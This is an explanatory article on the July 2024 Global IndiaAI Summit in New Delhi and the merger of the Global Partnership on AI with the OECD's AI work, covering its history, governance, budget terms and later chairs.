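# The Global IndiaAI Summit 2024, India's chairing of the Global Partnership on AI, and its merger with the OECD's AI work

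## What was the Global IndiaAI Summit, and how was it connected to GPAI?

The Global IndiaAI Summit was a two-day conference on artificial intelligence that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) ran in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. Most of it concerned India's own AI programme. At a closed meeting in the same venue on the first afternoon, ministers of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) announced a merger with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly high-income countries. India does not belong to the OECD, but it chaired GPAI that year and hosted both events. The conference and the ministers' meeting shared some speakers, but only the ministers could make decisions for GPAI.

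### What GPAI was

GPAI began as a Canadian and French proposal. On 7 June 2018, the two governments called for an "international study group" in which officials, scientists, companies and civil society would pool research on AI and its consequences (Government of Canada, *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). By May 2019, the plan was for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence with a steering committee, a secretariat and working groups. India was one of seven prospective participants that had expressed interest (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). The founders meant to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that summer.

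The launch slipped by almost a year. Every G7 government except the United States supported the panel at Biarritz, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), which attributes the later change of name to the Trump administration's dislike of any echo of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The new name came before American membership, however. G7 leaders acknowledged a "Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence" at Biarritz in August 2019, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a repost of the French launch release. American objections may still have prompted the change. (The Brookings commentary also puts the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early: Canada held the post in 2018 and France in 2019.)

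The European Union and fourteen countries, including India and the United States, launched GPAI on 15 June 2020. In the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they pledged to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied projects. They set up four working groups, covering responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Their shared basis was the OECD Recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles adopted in 2019.

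GPAI had no power to regulate. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership created no legally binding rights or obligations, and the partnership worked on applying AI principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Its work excluded national defence. Working groups could produce reports, datasets or software tools and recommend ways of putting the principles into practice. Members hoped this work would inform their policies, but they did not have to act on it.

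Governments ran the partnership through a Council that met in two forms. The Ministerial Council, made up of ministers or their deputies, normally met once a year, admitted new members and issued public statements. The Executive Council, made up of officials, met three times a year to approve projects and budgets and to appoint experts. A proposal that any member objected to needed a two-thirds majority unless the rules provided otherwise. The experts formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group and carried out the projects in working groups. They came from science, industry, trade unions, civil society and international organisations, and served as individuals for three-year terms. A Steering Committee linked the governments and the experts. It had six seats for each, with one government seat reserved for an emerging or developing country.

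GPAI's staff support was also split. A secretariat at the OECD in Paris served the Council and the Steering Committee, and members were expected to fund it through equal voluntary contributions. The experts relied on Expert Support Centres, which were nationally funded institutes in Montreal, Paris and, later, Tokyo. Although OECD staff ran the secretariat, every GPAI publication had to carry a notice that GPAI was a separate entity and did not speak for the OECD.

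### How India came to the chair

Three members shared the chair at any time, as incoming chair, lead chair and outgoing chair. The Council elected only the incoming chair, by simple majority, and that country then served for three years, one in each role. The lead chair presided over Council meetings, could call extra meetings of the Executive Council, and was the main public spokesperson for the members.

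India nominated itself for chair in 2022 and won more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes, according to Digital India's government web page *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. In a declaration adopted in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, the ministers of GPAI (2022) welcomed "the election of India as Incoming Chair for 2023" and named Japan as lead chair for that year. Indian coverage did not always clearly distinguish the two roles. The trade-press report *India to take over as chair of Global Partnership on AI* (2022) described a "symbolic takeover from France", although it also listed Japan as lead chair. India was lead chair in 2024, with Japan as outgoing chair and Serbia as incoming chair.

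### Three meetings at one venue

The lead chair hosted GPAI's annual summit by default, but members could agree otherwise. Japan hosted the 2022 summit as incoming chair, and India did the same in December 2023. The ministers' meeting in July 2024, during India's year as lead chair, was therefore additional to the annual summit. People confuse the three Indian events below partly because they all took place at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi.

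| | GPAI Summit | Global IndiaAI Summit | Sixth GPAI Ministerial Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12–14 December 2023 | 3–4 July 2024 | 3 July 2024 |
| Character | GPAI's annual summit | National conference with some GPAI sessions | Closed meeting of GPAI members, in person and online |
| India's position | Host and incoming chair | Organiser, through MeitY | Host and lead chair |
| Ministers' text | 2023 Ministerial Declaration | None of its own | 2024 New Delhi Declaration |

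Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the December 2023 summit, according to PMIndia's *In India, we are witnessing an AI innovation spirit*. The press has called both ministerial texts the "New Delhi Declaration", but the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists them separately, under December 2023 and July 2024. The header of Digital India's *Global IndiaAI Summit* page puts the event at the India Habitat Centre on 24–31 July, while the text beneath it gives 3–4 July. The ministry's agenda and its official report both confirm 3–4 July, and the report places the summit at Bharat Mandapam.

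### The national programme

The July conference followed the plan of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme approved by the Indian cabinet on 7 March 2024. Its budget is Rs 10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), or about USD 1.25 billion, over five years. The mission's own website, IndiaAI (2024), mistakenly gives the figure as $11.2 billion in its account of the opening ceremony. Computing capacity takes the largest share of the budget, Rs 4,563.36 crore or 44 percent, according to a ministerial answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament.

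The mission has seven "pillars". The agenda from IndiaAI (2024) lists twelve side events, seven of which correspond to one pillar each. The middle column below follows PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI Mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*.

| Pillar | What the mission is to provide | Session at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 10,000 or more GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models | India's Infrastructure Readiness for AI |
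| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models, including models for critical sectors | Large Language Models |
| Datasets Platform | A single point of access to non-personal data | Data Ecosystem |
| Application Development | Applications for problems that ministries and states submit | Real World AI Solutions |
| FutureSkills | More university courses, and data labs in smaller cities | Empowering Talent through AI Education & Skilling |
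| Startup Financing | Funding for AI startups | From Seed to Scale |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, self-assessment checklists and guidelines | Ensuring Safety, Trust, and Governance |

The other five sessions covered global health, farming, AI skills for civil servants, sharing AI resources through GPAI, and the priorities of the Global South. Some had a real link to GPAI. The farming session built on an earlier online GPAI meeting, and the agenda listed Inma Martinez, who chaired GPAI's expert group, as a keynote speaker. But most of the programme concerned Indian policy, and even the health session, which carried GPAI's name, listed no officials from other member governments as speakers. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *GPAI Convening on Global Health and AI* (2024) overstates the connection by presenting the whole summit as one of India's initiatives as lead chair.

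The Indian government's speakers at the opening ceremony were Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology; his junior minister, Jitin Prasada; and two senior ministry officials, S. Krishnan and Abhishek Singh. The other speakers included Hiroshi Yoshida, a Japanese vice-minister; Debjani Ghosh of NASSCOM, the Indian software industry association; and Srinivas Narayanan of OpenAI. Vaishnaw argued that the world needed common basic principles for dealing with AI, and promised public investment in shared platforms that anyone could build on. Narayanan said OpenAI would like to work with the IndiaAI Mission.

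The panellists were more specific and sometimes questioned the government's plans. Sambit Sahu of Krutrim, the AI company of the Indian ride-hailing group Ola, urged the government to acquire more than the mission's 10,000 GPUs, saying that OpenAI had secured over 25,000 for a single model. In the language-model session, Mohit Sewak of NVIDIA argued that one model could not serve all of India's languages. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research said that existing models had an outsider's view of Indian culture, and that nobody could build a model free of bias because people did not agree on what bias was. These remarks are known from the ministry's summaries in the official summit report on GPAI's website. They were the panellists' individual views and did not commit GPAI or its members to anything.

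The same report gives attendance as 2,000 people in the hall and more than 10,000 online. 5 Dariya News' *Two days' Global INDIAai Summit 2024 kickstarted today at New Delhi* (2024) put first-day attendance at "1000+". The two in-person figures need not conflict, since the larger one covers both days, but both are best read as a host's round estimates. The ministry also reported that every session was full, which is plausible. Its claim that India had "set the global discourse" on making AI accessible to all is a host's praise of its own event, and a list of sessions cannot support it.

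### The closed GPAI meetings

GPAI's own business took place in a separate room, by invitation only. On 3 July the Executive Council met from 11:00 to 13:30 and the Ministerial Council from 14:30 to 16:30, while the side events went on elsewhere in the building. While the ministers discussed GPAI's future, the conference audience could choose between a session on AI applications and one on computing infrastructure. A further GPAI session, a follow-up to an innovation workshop, took place on 4 July. (The roundtable on the Global South was also by invitation, but it was a side event of the conference and not a meeting of a GPAI body.)

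Prasada chaired the ministers' meeting, according to the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024). Yoshida spoke for Japan as outgoing chair and Jelena Begovic for Serbia as incoming chair. Jerry Sheehan of the OECD and Tawfik Jelassi of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, also attended. Prasada and Yoshida had both addressed the public that morning. Prasada promoted an Indian spending programme then, but in the afternoon he presided over a partnership of 28 countries and the European Union.

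The official summit report conflates these two roles. In his foreword, Vaishnaw wrote that "all participants" at the summit had reached a consensus on GPAI's future, and the ministry listed the merger with the OECD's AI work among the summit's outcomes. But the startup founders, students and company executives at the side events had no say in the consensus. The Press Information Bureau's same-day release more accurately credits it to GPAI's members.

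The ministers met in New Delhi in July 2024 because India had offered to host them. In a concept note dated 26 June, GPAI's secretariat recorded India's proposal for "an exceptional Council meeting in July" and said Serbia would host the regular year-end meeting (GPAI, 2024). The OECD's arrangement to host the secretariat was due to expire on 30 June, three days before the ministers met.

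## Why did GPAI need a new arrangement with the OECD?

GPAI needed a new arrangement because the agreement under which the OECD hosted its secretariat ended in December 2023, and GPAI's members had failed to negotiate a replacement. That month, GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi and promised to strengthen the partnership's independence. Less than seven months later, they announced its merger with the OECD's AI work.

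### The promise of independence

Members were still negotiating the ministers' text in the week of the December summit, and Ashwini Vaishnaw told reporters beforehand that he hoped they would reach consensus (Magzter). The Ministerial Council approved the 2023 Ministerial Declaration at its fifth meeting, on 13 December. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior minister for information technology, said the meeting had lasted four and a half hours and that all 29 members had adopted the text, according to Rediff Money's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023).

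Chandrasekhar also said members had agreed that GPAI would play a central role in shaping AI governance, but the wording they approved was weaker. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), ministers committed to "positioning GPAI as a nodal initiative" with a key role in global cooperation on AI. (In Indian official usage, a nodal agency is the one that coordinates work on a subject.) On regulation, they promised only to continue working within their own jurisdictions.

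In the same paragraph, ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity", but did not say what it should be independent of. They could have meant a separate organisation with its own staff, or just a distinct name and programme of work. They went on to support closer engagement with the OECD, the G20, the G7 and UN bodies to avoid duplicating effort, which fits the second meaning at least as well.

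Indian officials had already used similar language to express a larger ambition. In October 2023, GPAI held a session in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN conference. Kavita Bhatia of India's IT ministry said there that India wanted GPAI to have an "independent identity" and to become the point of contact for AI information, standards and frameworks, as the World Health Organization (WHO) is for health. This wording comes from the transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023). The rough live captions from IGF (2023) include the WHO comparison but not the words "independent identity", so the evidence for that exact phrase is weaker.

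It was a big ambition because GPAI, unlike the WHO, had no founding treaty, no staff of its own and no compulsory contributions from its member states. In her presentation, Bhatia did not explain how GPAI would acquire these, or whether its secretariat should leave the OECD.

The 2023 Ministerial Declaration left the secretariat's future open too. Ministers praised its work but did not say who would host it. They also backed India's plan, as lead chair for 2024, to promote projects that would widen access to computing power, datasets and other AI resources. The secretariat was to support India during that year, but its hosting arrangement covered only the first half.

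### The expiring agreement

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France. GPAI's members negotiated over a new memorandum during 2023, but the talks "did not conclude successfully", according to GPAI's concept note. Members then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, so they could agree on a lasting model for governing the partnership.

At the December summit, the Executive Council and the Ministerial Council both welcomed a proposal from "the Chair" for a small working group on GPAI's future structure. The secretariat's note did not name the country holding the chair, which was passing from Japan to India that month. Ministers therefore knew that GPAI's structure was under review when they approved the 2023 Ministerial Declaration, but they did not mention the review in it.

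It is not publicly known why the talks failed. The concept note gives no reason, and no participant appears to have given one since. Some governments' broader preferences are on record. India wanted a more prominent and independent GPAI. Canada and France had originally envisioned an independent institution that they would lead, according to Brookings, while the United States had supported OECD hosting so that GPAI would coordinate closely with the OECD's own AI work. These aims conflict, but the evidence for them comes from outside the negotiations, so it does not establish what each government asked for in 2023 or which disagreement was decisive.

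### Two options and a deadline

The working group began with 18 interested members. They discussed what GPAI was for, how countries should take part, what it should produce and how members should govern it. The group then offered the Executive Council two options:

- keep GPAI's governance structure, but move the secretariat outside the OECD; or
- create a joint body with the OECD that would keep the GPAI name.

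Either option would have ended the existing arrangement, in which the OECD hosted a secretariat for a separate partnership. The Executive Council chose the joint body on 7 March, and most of the remaining work concerned that body's rules.

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| January–May | The working group meets five times |
| 7 March | The Executive Council chooses the joint body |
| 4 June | The Executive Council approves a detailed proposal, subject to clarifications about the Expert Support Centres |
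| 7 June | A revised version appears; further changes follow at one member's request |
| 26 June | The Executive Council agrees final clarifications and approves the concept note |
| 28 June | Deadline for ministers to comment in writing, with silence counting as approval |
| 30 June | The extended hosting arrangement expires |

The secretariat recorded the March decision but not the arguments behind it. Members may have been put off the first option because they would have had less than four months to find a new host. The secretariat also noted that the joint body would use the OECD's financial rules, so members would not need a new memorandum for funding. They had just failed to reach that kind of agreement.

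The new arrangement would also be cheaper. According to the concept note, existing contributions to the secretariat were EUR 54,000, apparently per member per year. Countries that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget would initially pay EUR 20,000. The secretariat also argued that a merger would avoid having two overlapping secretariats. These administrative reasons are sensible, but the secretariat was housed at the OECD and its own future was at stake. In public, OECD (2024) described the merger more simply, as a way to combine the two bodies' expertise and extend their reach.

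When the Executive Council chose the joint body, it asked the working group to "retain the identity and brand of GPAI". It also wanted inclusive participation by countries, operations that served the members, and easier engagement with experts. It did not use the word "independent" in this list. In the New Delhi Declaration (GPAI, 2024), ministers recalled their earlier statement about an independent identity, but in that paragraph they expressly reaffirmed only their commitment to a diverse membership.

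The June changes concerned who would have influence in the joint body. On 4 June, the Executive Council wanted a clearer role for the Expert Support Centres. After 7 June, a member that the note does not name asked for further changes and obtained clarifications about members' equal footing and their oversight of the budget. Both points mattered particularly to countries outside the OECD, which would be joining a body that worked under OECD rules.

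The deadline for ministers' written comments was five days before they met in New Delhi. If none of them objected, they had already approved the merger before the meeting where they announced it.

### Did GPAI have deeper problems?

Members had to act in the first half of 2024 because their agreement was expiring, but that does not explain why they gave up a separate partnership when they did. The fullest published account of GPAI's difficulties is the September 2024 Brookings commentary, which attributes them to control by two founders, unstable funding and a disputed mission. The commentary does not discuss the failed talks, and it is favourable to the OECD, whose "proven track record" it contrasts with GPAI's. Its claims need checking against what GPAI's own officials and experts said.

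Brookings argues that GPAI's two founders, Canada and France, built it so that their national centres oversaw all the substantive work. Other governments and the OECD had no clear way to contribute, and members felt little ownership of the results.

There is good evidence that France and Canada carried unusual weight in GPAI. According to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025), the Montreal centre supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance, while Inria, a French research institute, supported work on the future of work. Alan Paic, who headed GPAI's secretariat, said in Kyoto that France and Canada had historically provided the basic budget for projects, according to the IGF captions.

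"Control" is too strong a word, though, since the Council of all members approved projects and budgets. The co-chairs of the responsible AI group came from universities in Montreal and Paris, but the data governance group had one British and one Slovenian co-chair, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). The Government of Slovenia wrote in *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) that Slovenian experts took an active part in GPAI's work. The government was welcoming the merger and had little reason to raise past complaints, but its statement suggests that this small founding member believed it had a real role.

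People inside GPAI also described the same structure as a strength. Inma Martinez, the experts' chair, praised its "decentralized and federated governance" in the Digital Watch transcript. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who co-chaired the Steering Committee, said GPAI's value lay in its experts and the involvement of different stakeholders. He proposed giving the experts more support by opening a third centre in Tokyo, for which Japan was trying to find money and staff. CEIMIA reported that GPAI had three centres by March 2024.

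Martinez and Brookings were looking at different things. Work spread across national institutes is more decentralised than work run from one headquarters, but two centres could still seem closed to a government without its own institute. Neither Martinez nor Iida was discussing a merger, so their praise for the expert structure is not evidence that they opposed one.

**Unstable funding** is the best supported of the three criticisms. Brookings says that to attract members, GPAI's founders let them expect minimal, voluntary or in-kind contributions. Foreign governments also found it almost impossible to give money to Canadian and French government centres. The uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover and slowed the partnership's early work.

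Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least USD 5 million to 7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. If all 29 GPAI members had paid EUR 54,000 annually, they would have raised about EUR 1.6 million. The comparison is rough because Canada, France and Japan paid for their centres separately, but it suggests how little the common budget could cover and why a secretariat outside the OECD would have been hard to finance.

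The experts were also short of project money. Their 2024 plan contained 25 projects, 12 of them new. According to GPAI's expert report, they told member governments that the new proposals needed funding beyond what Canada and France provided, and invited governments to adopt them. Paic had said a month earlier that a new mechanism would allow all members to contribute. By late 2023, the secretariat and the experts were both trying to reduce GPAI's dependence on its two founders.

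Many experts joined GPAI expecting to make policy recommendations, according to Brookings. But the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere, including at the OECD, and that GPAI should produce practical tools. Brookings says this disagreement frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking AI incidents.

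The experts, by contrast, reported delivering 18 projects in 2023. In Kyoto, Martinez said GPAI was testing an online portal in Singapore, France, Germany and Poland that helped small businesses find suitable AI products. She also cited a proposal that companies releasing generative AI models should provide a way to detect the models' output. In her foreword to the GPAI report, she wrote that executive orders and AI directives had incorporated some of the experts' work, but she did not identify the provisions. The number of projects measures activity and gives little indication of how many governments or businesses used the results.

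GPAI's members seem to have shared some of Brookings' concern. Iida said Japan had recognised at the start of its term as lead chair that GPAI needed to communicate its message better to the rest of the world. In the GPAI declaration of December 2023, ministers promised to make the partnership's work more visible and to help put it into use "wherever feasible", which suggests that governments were not yet using it widely.

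The disagreement about GPAI's purpose was also visible at the Kyoto session, more than three years after the launch. Martinez, the head of the expert group, stressed that the detection project was real technology, not a policy or a framework. Bhatia, speaking for India as the incoming chair, wanted GPAI to be the place the world went for AI standards and frameworks.

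## What did ministers agree in July 2024, and how does the merged body work?

Ministers announced that GPAI and the OECD's AI work would become one body, which would include every member of both and keep the GPAI name. Its rules are in the concept note annexed to the ministers' declaration. India and the other non-OECD members have the same rights as OECD countries, but the OECD runs the secretariat, and OECD members adopt the final budget.

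### Approval before announcement

Ministers had probably approved the merger before they met on 3 July, since their written comments on the concept note were due by 28 June. NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts GPAI's Tokyo centre, sent a representative to the New Delhi meeting and described it in *Participation in GPAI Mid-year Summit and Global IndiaAI Summit 2024* (2024) as an "ad-hoc summit" that followed the agreement to integrate.

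The ministers' wording suggests the same order. In GPAI's 2024 New Delhi Declaration, they "announce" the integrated partnership (paragraph 9) and "note" the preparatory work on its rules (paragraph 7), but never approve the concept note. GPAI does not appear to have published the result of the written procedure, though an unresolved objection would have made the announcement very awkward.

Governments' public statements did not clearly separate the two steps. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that Australia had supported the creation of the partnership at the New Delhi meeting. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau release from that evening, *GPAI members come to a consensus about the future vision of GPAI* (2024), also gives the impression that members reached agreement that day. Ministers may well have repeated their support at the meeting, but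 the Executive Council had already finished the rules on 26 June.

### What the declaration contains

The terms of the merger are in paragraphs 6 to 16 of the declaration:

| Paragraph | What ministers stated |
|---|---|
| 6 | They recalled GPAI's "unique and independent identity" and reaffirmed the aim of a diverse membership |
| 7–8 | They noted the work on GPAI's future and acknowledged the OECD's support since GPAI began |
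| 9 | They announced the integrated partnership, on the basis of the OECD Recommendation on AI |
| 10–11 | They invited all countries to join, and promised to work with UN agencies and others case by case |
| 12–13 | Members will decide on new members, observers and priorities by consensus, and will participate equally |
| 14–15 | Three bodies will govern the partnership, and the two expert networks will merge |
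| 16 | The partnership "may consider" developing its own working methods |

Paragraph 16 is weaker than the corresponding rule in GPAI's concept note, which lets members decide their working methods by consensus. The wording matters because the merged body otherwise operates under the OECD's rules of procedure. In paragraph 19, ministers welcomed Serbia's election as lead chair "for 2024-25", a phrase that later made it harder to tell when India's term ended.

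In the text they agreed in July 2024, ministers recalled GPAI's independent identity three paragraphs before joining it to the OECD. The two are consistent if by independence ministers meant, in 2023, a distinct name, membership and programme, since the merger preserved all three. GPAI still has its own ministerial council, and it admits countries that do not belong to the OECD.

If they meant a separate organisation, the merger ended it. Under the concept note, approved publications carry both the GPAI and OECD logos, whereas earlier ones had to state that GPAI was separate from the OECD. The merger also left little room for India's earlier idea of GPAI as a counterpart to the World Health Organization.

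In the Belgrade Declaration that December (GPAI, 2024), ministers no longer described the partnership as independent. They called it "unique, diverse and inclusive" and wrote of "convergence" with the OECD's work. They also confirmed that its official name was still GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

### The three governing bodies

| Body | Who takes part | What it does | How often it meets |
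|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers of all members, with senior stakeholder representatives | Gives overall direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions | About once a year |
| Plenary | All members, with stakeholders as observers | Agrees the work programme and budget, admits members, approves publications | At least twice a year |
| Steering Group | Interested governments, stakeholders, the three Expert Support Centres, co-chairs of expert groups | Prepares proposals but takes no decisions | About once a month |

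The stakeholders come from business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community. A chart by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications matches the three bodies with GPAI's old Ministerial Council, Executive Council and Steering Committee. The old and new bodies are similar, but the merger changed where and how members take decisions.

Under the old rules, ministers admitted new members, and a two-thirds majority could usually settle a disputed proposal. Now the Plenary admits members, and every decision needs consensus. When the merged body launched, 38 of its 44 member countries belonged to the OECD, enough to win any majority vote. Requiring consensus protects the other six, but it also lets any one of the 38 keep a new country out.

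Even when decisions are made by consensus, a country can be absent while others prepare the proposals. The old Steering Committee reserved a government seat for an emerging or developing country, but the concept note contains no such guarantee for the new Steering Group. For the rest of 2024, the group was to combine the governments on GPAI's Steering Committee with those on the bureau, or leadership group, of the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. That made 15 countries and the European Union. Of the countries, only India and Serbia were not OECD members.

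The Steering Group has no formal decision-making power, but it prepares agendas and the work programme. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* refers to the group's "important role" in shaping that programme. From 2025, the Plenary was to choose the group's members each year, so countries outside the OECD could seek more seats.

### One expert community

The merger combined GPAI's Multistakeholder Expert Group with ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts. GPAI brought four working groups and the OECD six, on subjects such as AI incidents, privacy, and computing and climate. Governments nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others to improve the balance of disciplines, regions and gender. Experts no longer serve fixed terms. The community has more than 500 members, according to the OECD's description of GPAI's governance.

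The Expert Support Centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo each have a seat on the Steering Group and attend the Plenary as observers. Canada, France and Japan still fund the centres. The merger also lets other members designate national AI institutes to join the expert community, but these institutes do not get the same seats.

### How a report gets published

Suppose that members want a report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If the subject is in the agreed work programme, the report goes through six steps under the concept note:

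1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on the revised outline.
4. The secretariat writes the full report in consultation with the experts.
5. The Plenary asks for changes, or approves the report and "declassifies" it, the OECD's term for clearing a document for release.
6. The secretariat publishes it on GPAI's web page, which the OECD hosts, with both logos.

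Delegates are to receive documents three weeks before a Plenary meeting. They can also approve a report in writing between meetings. The Plenary decides by consensus in both cases, so a single government can delay a report.

Under this procedure, the OECD secretariat drafts official reports, experts advise on them, and governments approve them. In the old GPAI, the experts carried out projects themselves. The change should bring the work closer to what governments want; Brookings saw the old GPAI's distance from government priorities as a weakness. It also gives the experts less control over what appears under GPAI's name.

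Under the concept note, experts and centres can also run projects outside the official programme, or as a complement to it, under a separate "affiliated" brand. They must tell members about these projects through the secretariat, and members then have three weeks to comment. The projects do not need the Plenary's approval, but they cannot use the partnership's budget or the main GPAI brand.

Affiliated projects now carry the label "GPAI Associated Project". One of them grew out of a workshop that the Tokyo centre ran in May 2025. According to the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025), more than 170 people attended, and one group discussed how AI models neglect less widely used languages and suggested open multilingual datasets, among other ideas. The centres then planned a 2026 project to develop datasets and models that reflect different languages and cultures.

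That project is one of nine that the centres are supporting "under the 2026 Work Plan", according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. Members evidently now list associated projects in the plan, so the separation is less sharp than the concept note suggests. They may do the same for 2027. In May 2026, experts met in Rio de Janeiro for the first of these workshops held outside the centres' host cities. Task forces were to develop their ideas into proposals for the next work plan, according to NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026).

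### How equal is the "equal footing"?

The concept note defines equal footing as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect" of the partnership's operation. Members outside the OECD can therefore block a work programme, a new member or an observer, just as OECD countries can, and they can also chair the Plenary. In June 2024, the secretariat was arranging for citizens of all member countries to be eligible for its jobs, with selection on merit.

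These rights are substantial, but they apply only within the partnership. The OECD houses the secretariat, and its financial and data protection rules govern GPAI's activities. Any role for countries that are not full members must also comply with OECD rules.

The budget is the most important limit. The partnership approves its own budget, including the fees of members from outside the OECD, but that budget is "ultimately" part of the OECD's overall budget, which OECD members adopt. India can vote on the partnership's budget but not on the OECD's.

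The 38 OECD governments also sit in the Plenary, so they are unlikely to openly reject a budget they have just approved there. A general cut to OECD spending is a more plausible risk. It could shrink GPAI's work even if no one in the Plenary had objected to that work, and members outside the OECD would have no vote on the cut.

In return, each member outside the OECD pays EUR 20,000 a year instead of EUR 54,000, a cut of about 63 percent. There were six such members when the merger took place: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Together they would pay EUR 120,000 a year, compared with EUR 324,000 at the old rate.

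OECD countries pay no separate GPAI fee because they already contribute to the OECD's core budget, the secretariat's main source of money. The other six members pay EUR 120,000 in total, less than 8 percent of what the old GPAI's 29 members would have paid at EUR 54,000 each. The low fee makes membership easier to afford but leaves the secretariat financially dependent on OECD countries.

GPAI's members can therefore fairly be said to make decisions inside it on an equal footing, but this does not extend to the organisation that employs GPAI's staff and provides most of its money.

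### The first meetings

The first Plenary met at the OECD in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024. Members reviewed that year's work and discussed priorities for 2025, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024). Experts met alongside it, and one group considered the long-term future of AI. Most of those present were reluctant to treat the loss of human control over advanced AI as a near-term priority, although some were worried about it, according to DeMello (2024), in *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*. (DeMello was writing for a company whose chief executive attended.)

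The Council met in Belgrade on 4 December. According to GPAI's official summary (2025), all delegations supported the Belgrade Declaration, but one needed more time for internal approval. The chair ruled that the declaration would be adopted once every delegation had finished its procedures. EU governments finished theirs on 19 December, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024), so the declaration cannot have become final before then. NICT (2024) was therefore premature in reporting that the meeting had adopted it.

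The Belgrade meeting also showed how consensus works in practice. One delegation suggested a reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which ministers had reaffirmed in New Delhi five months earlier, but the chair left the reference out because members were "not fully aligned". Another delegation accepted the references to gender but recorded its own definition of the term in a footnote. The summary does not identify either delegation.

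In the declaration, ministers mostly promised more analysis and best practices on subjects from employment and intellectual property to farming and biotechnology. They also credited India with making GPAI more visible, partly through online meetings.

### When did India's chairing end?

India's time as chair ended with 2024, although the documents appear to conflict. Under the concept note, India and Slovakia were to co-chair the Plenary for the rest of that year, Slovakia because it chaired the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. But the Belgrade Declaration opens by saying that ministers met "under the leadership of Serbia and the Slovak Republic as GPAI Co-Chairs".

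Serbia chaired the Belgrade meeting before its own term began, as the concept note had assigned that Council meeting to the incoming chair. In the declaration, ministers called India the "2024 GPAI Lead Chair" and Serbia the "2025 GPAI co-Chair", and the Council summary uses similar labels. At the summit, the OECD's speaker welcomed Serbia as "incoming co-Chair" and thanked India and Slovakia as co-chairs, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024). The Government of Serbia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* also dates Serbia's term as lead chair to 2025.

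Under the old rules, India would have been outgoing chair in 2025, the last of its three years in GPAI's leadership. The concept note does not include an outgoing chair, so India seems to have lost that final year through the merger it announced. The note provides for the Plenary to choose a chair or co-chairs by consensus each year, whereas India had been elected.

| Year | Co-chairs | Co-chair from outside the OECD |
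|---|---|---|
| 2024, after the merger | India and Slovakia | India |
| 2025 | Serbia and Slovakia | Serbia |
| 2026 | Singapore and Korea | Singapore |

Singapore and Korea took over as co-chairs in 2026, according to IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). Each pair has combined one OECD country with one from outside, though no rule in the concept note requires this. The first two pairs resulted partly from transitional arrangements, since India and Serbia already held posts in the old GPAI. Singapore's selection is therefore better evidence that members take equal footing seriously.

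### A missed year for ministers

The GPAI Council has met less regularly than planned. In Belgrade, ministers agreed to meet next in Bratislava. In May 2025, Slovakia was still preparing a GPAI summit there for 25 and 26 November, with a Council meeting and a "Bratislava Declaration", according to the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025). The plan still depended on procedures in GPAI and the OECD.

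Slovakia did host an AI forum in Bratislava that week. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists the forum's three main events as a high-level AI summit, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on skills. It does not list a GPAI Council meeting among them, and the last GPAI declaration on the OECD's list is the one from Belgrade. The Council therefore probably did not meet in 2025, and the reason is not public.

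Ministers next met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, more than 14 months after Belgrade. The meeting produced a summary by the two co-chairs, published by GPAI (2026), rather than a declaration negotiated by ministers. The concept note allows for both the gap and the lighter format. It lets members change how often the Council meets, and the host normally has to pay.

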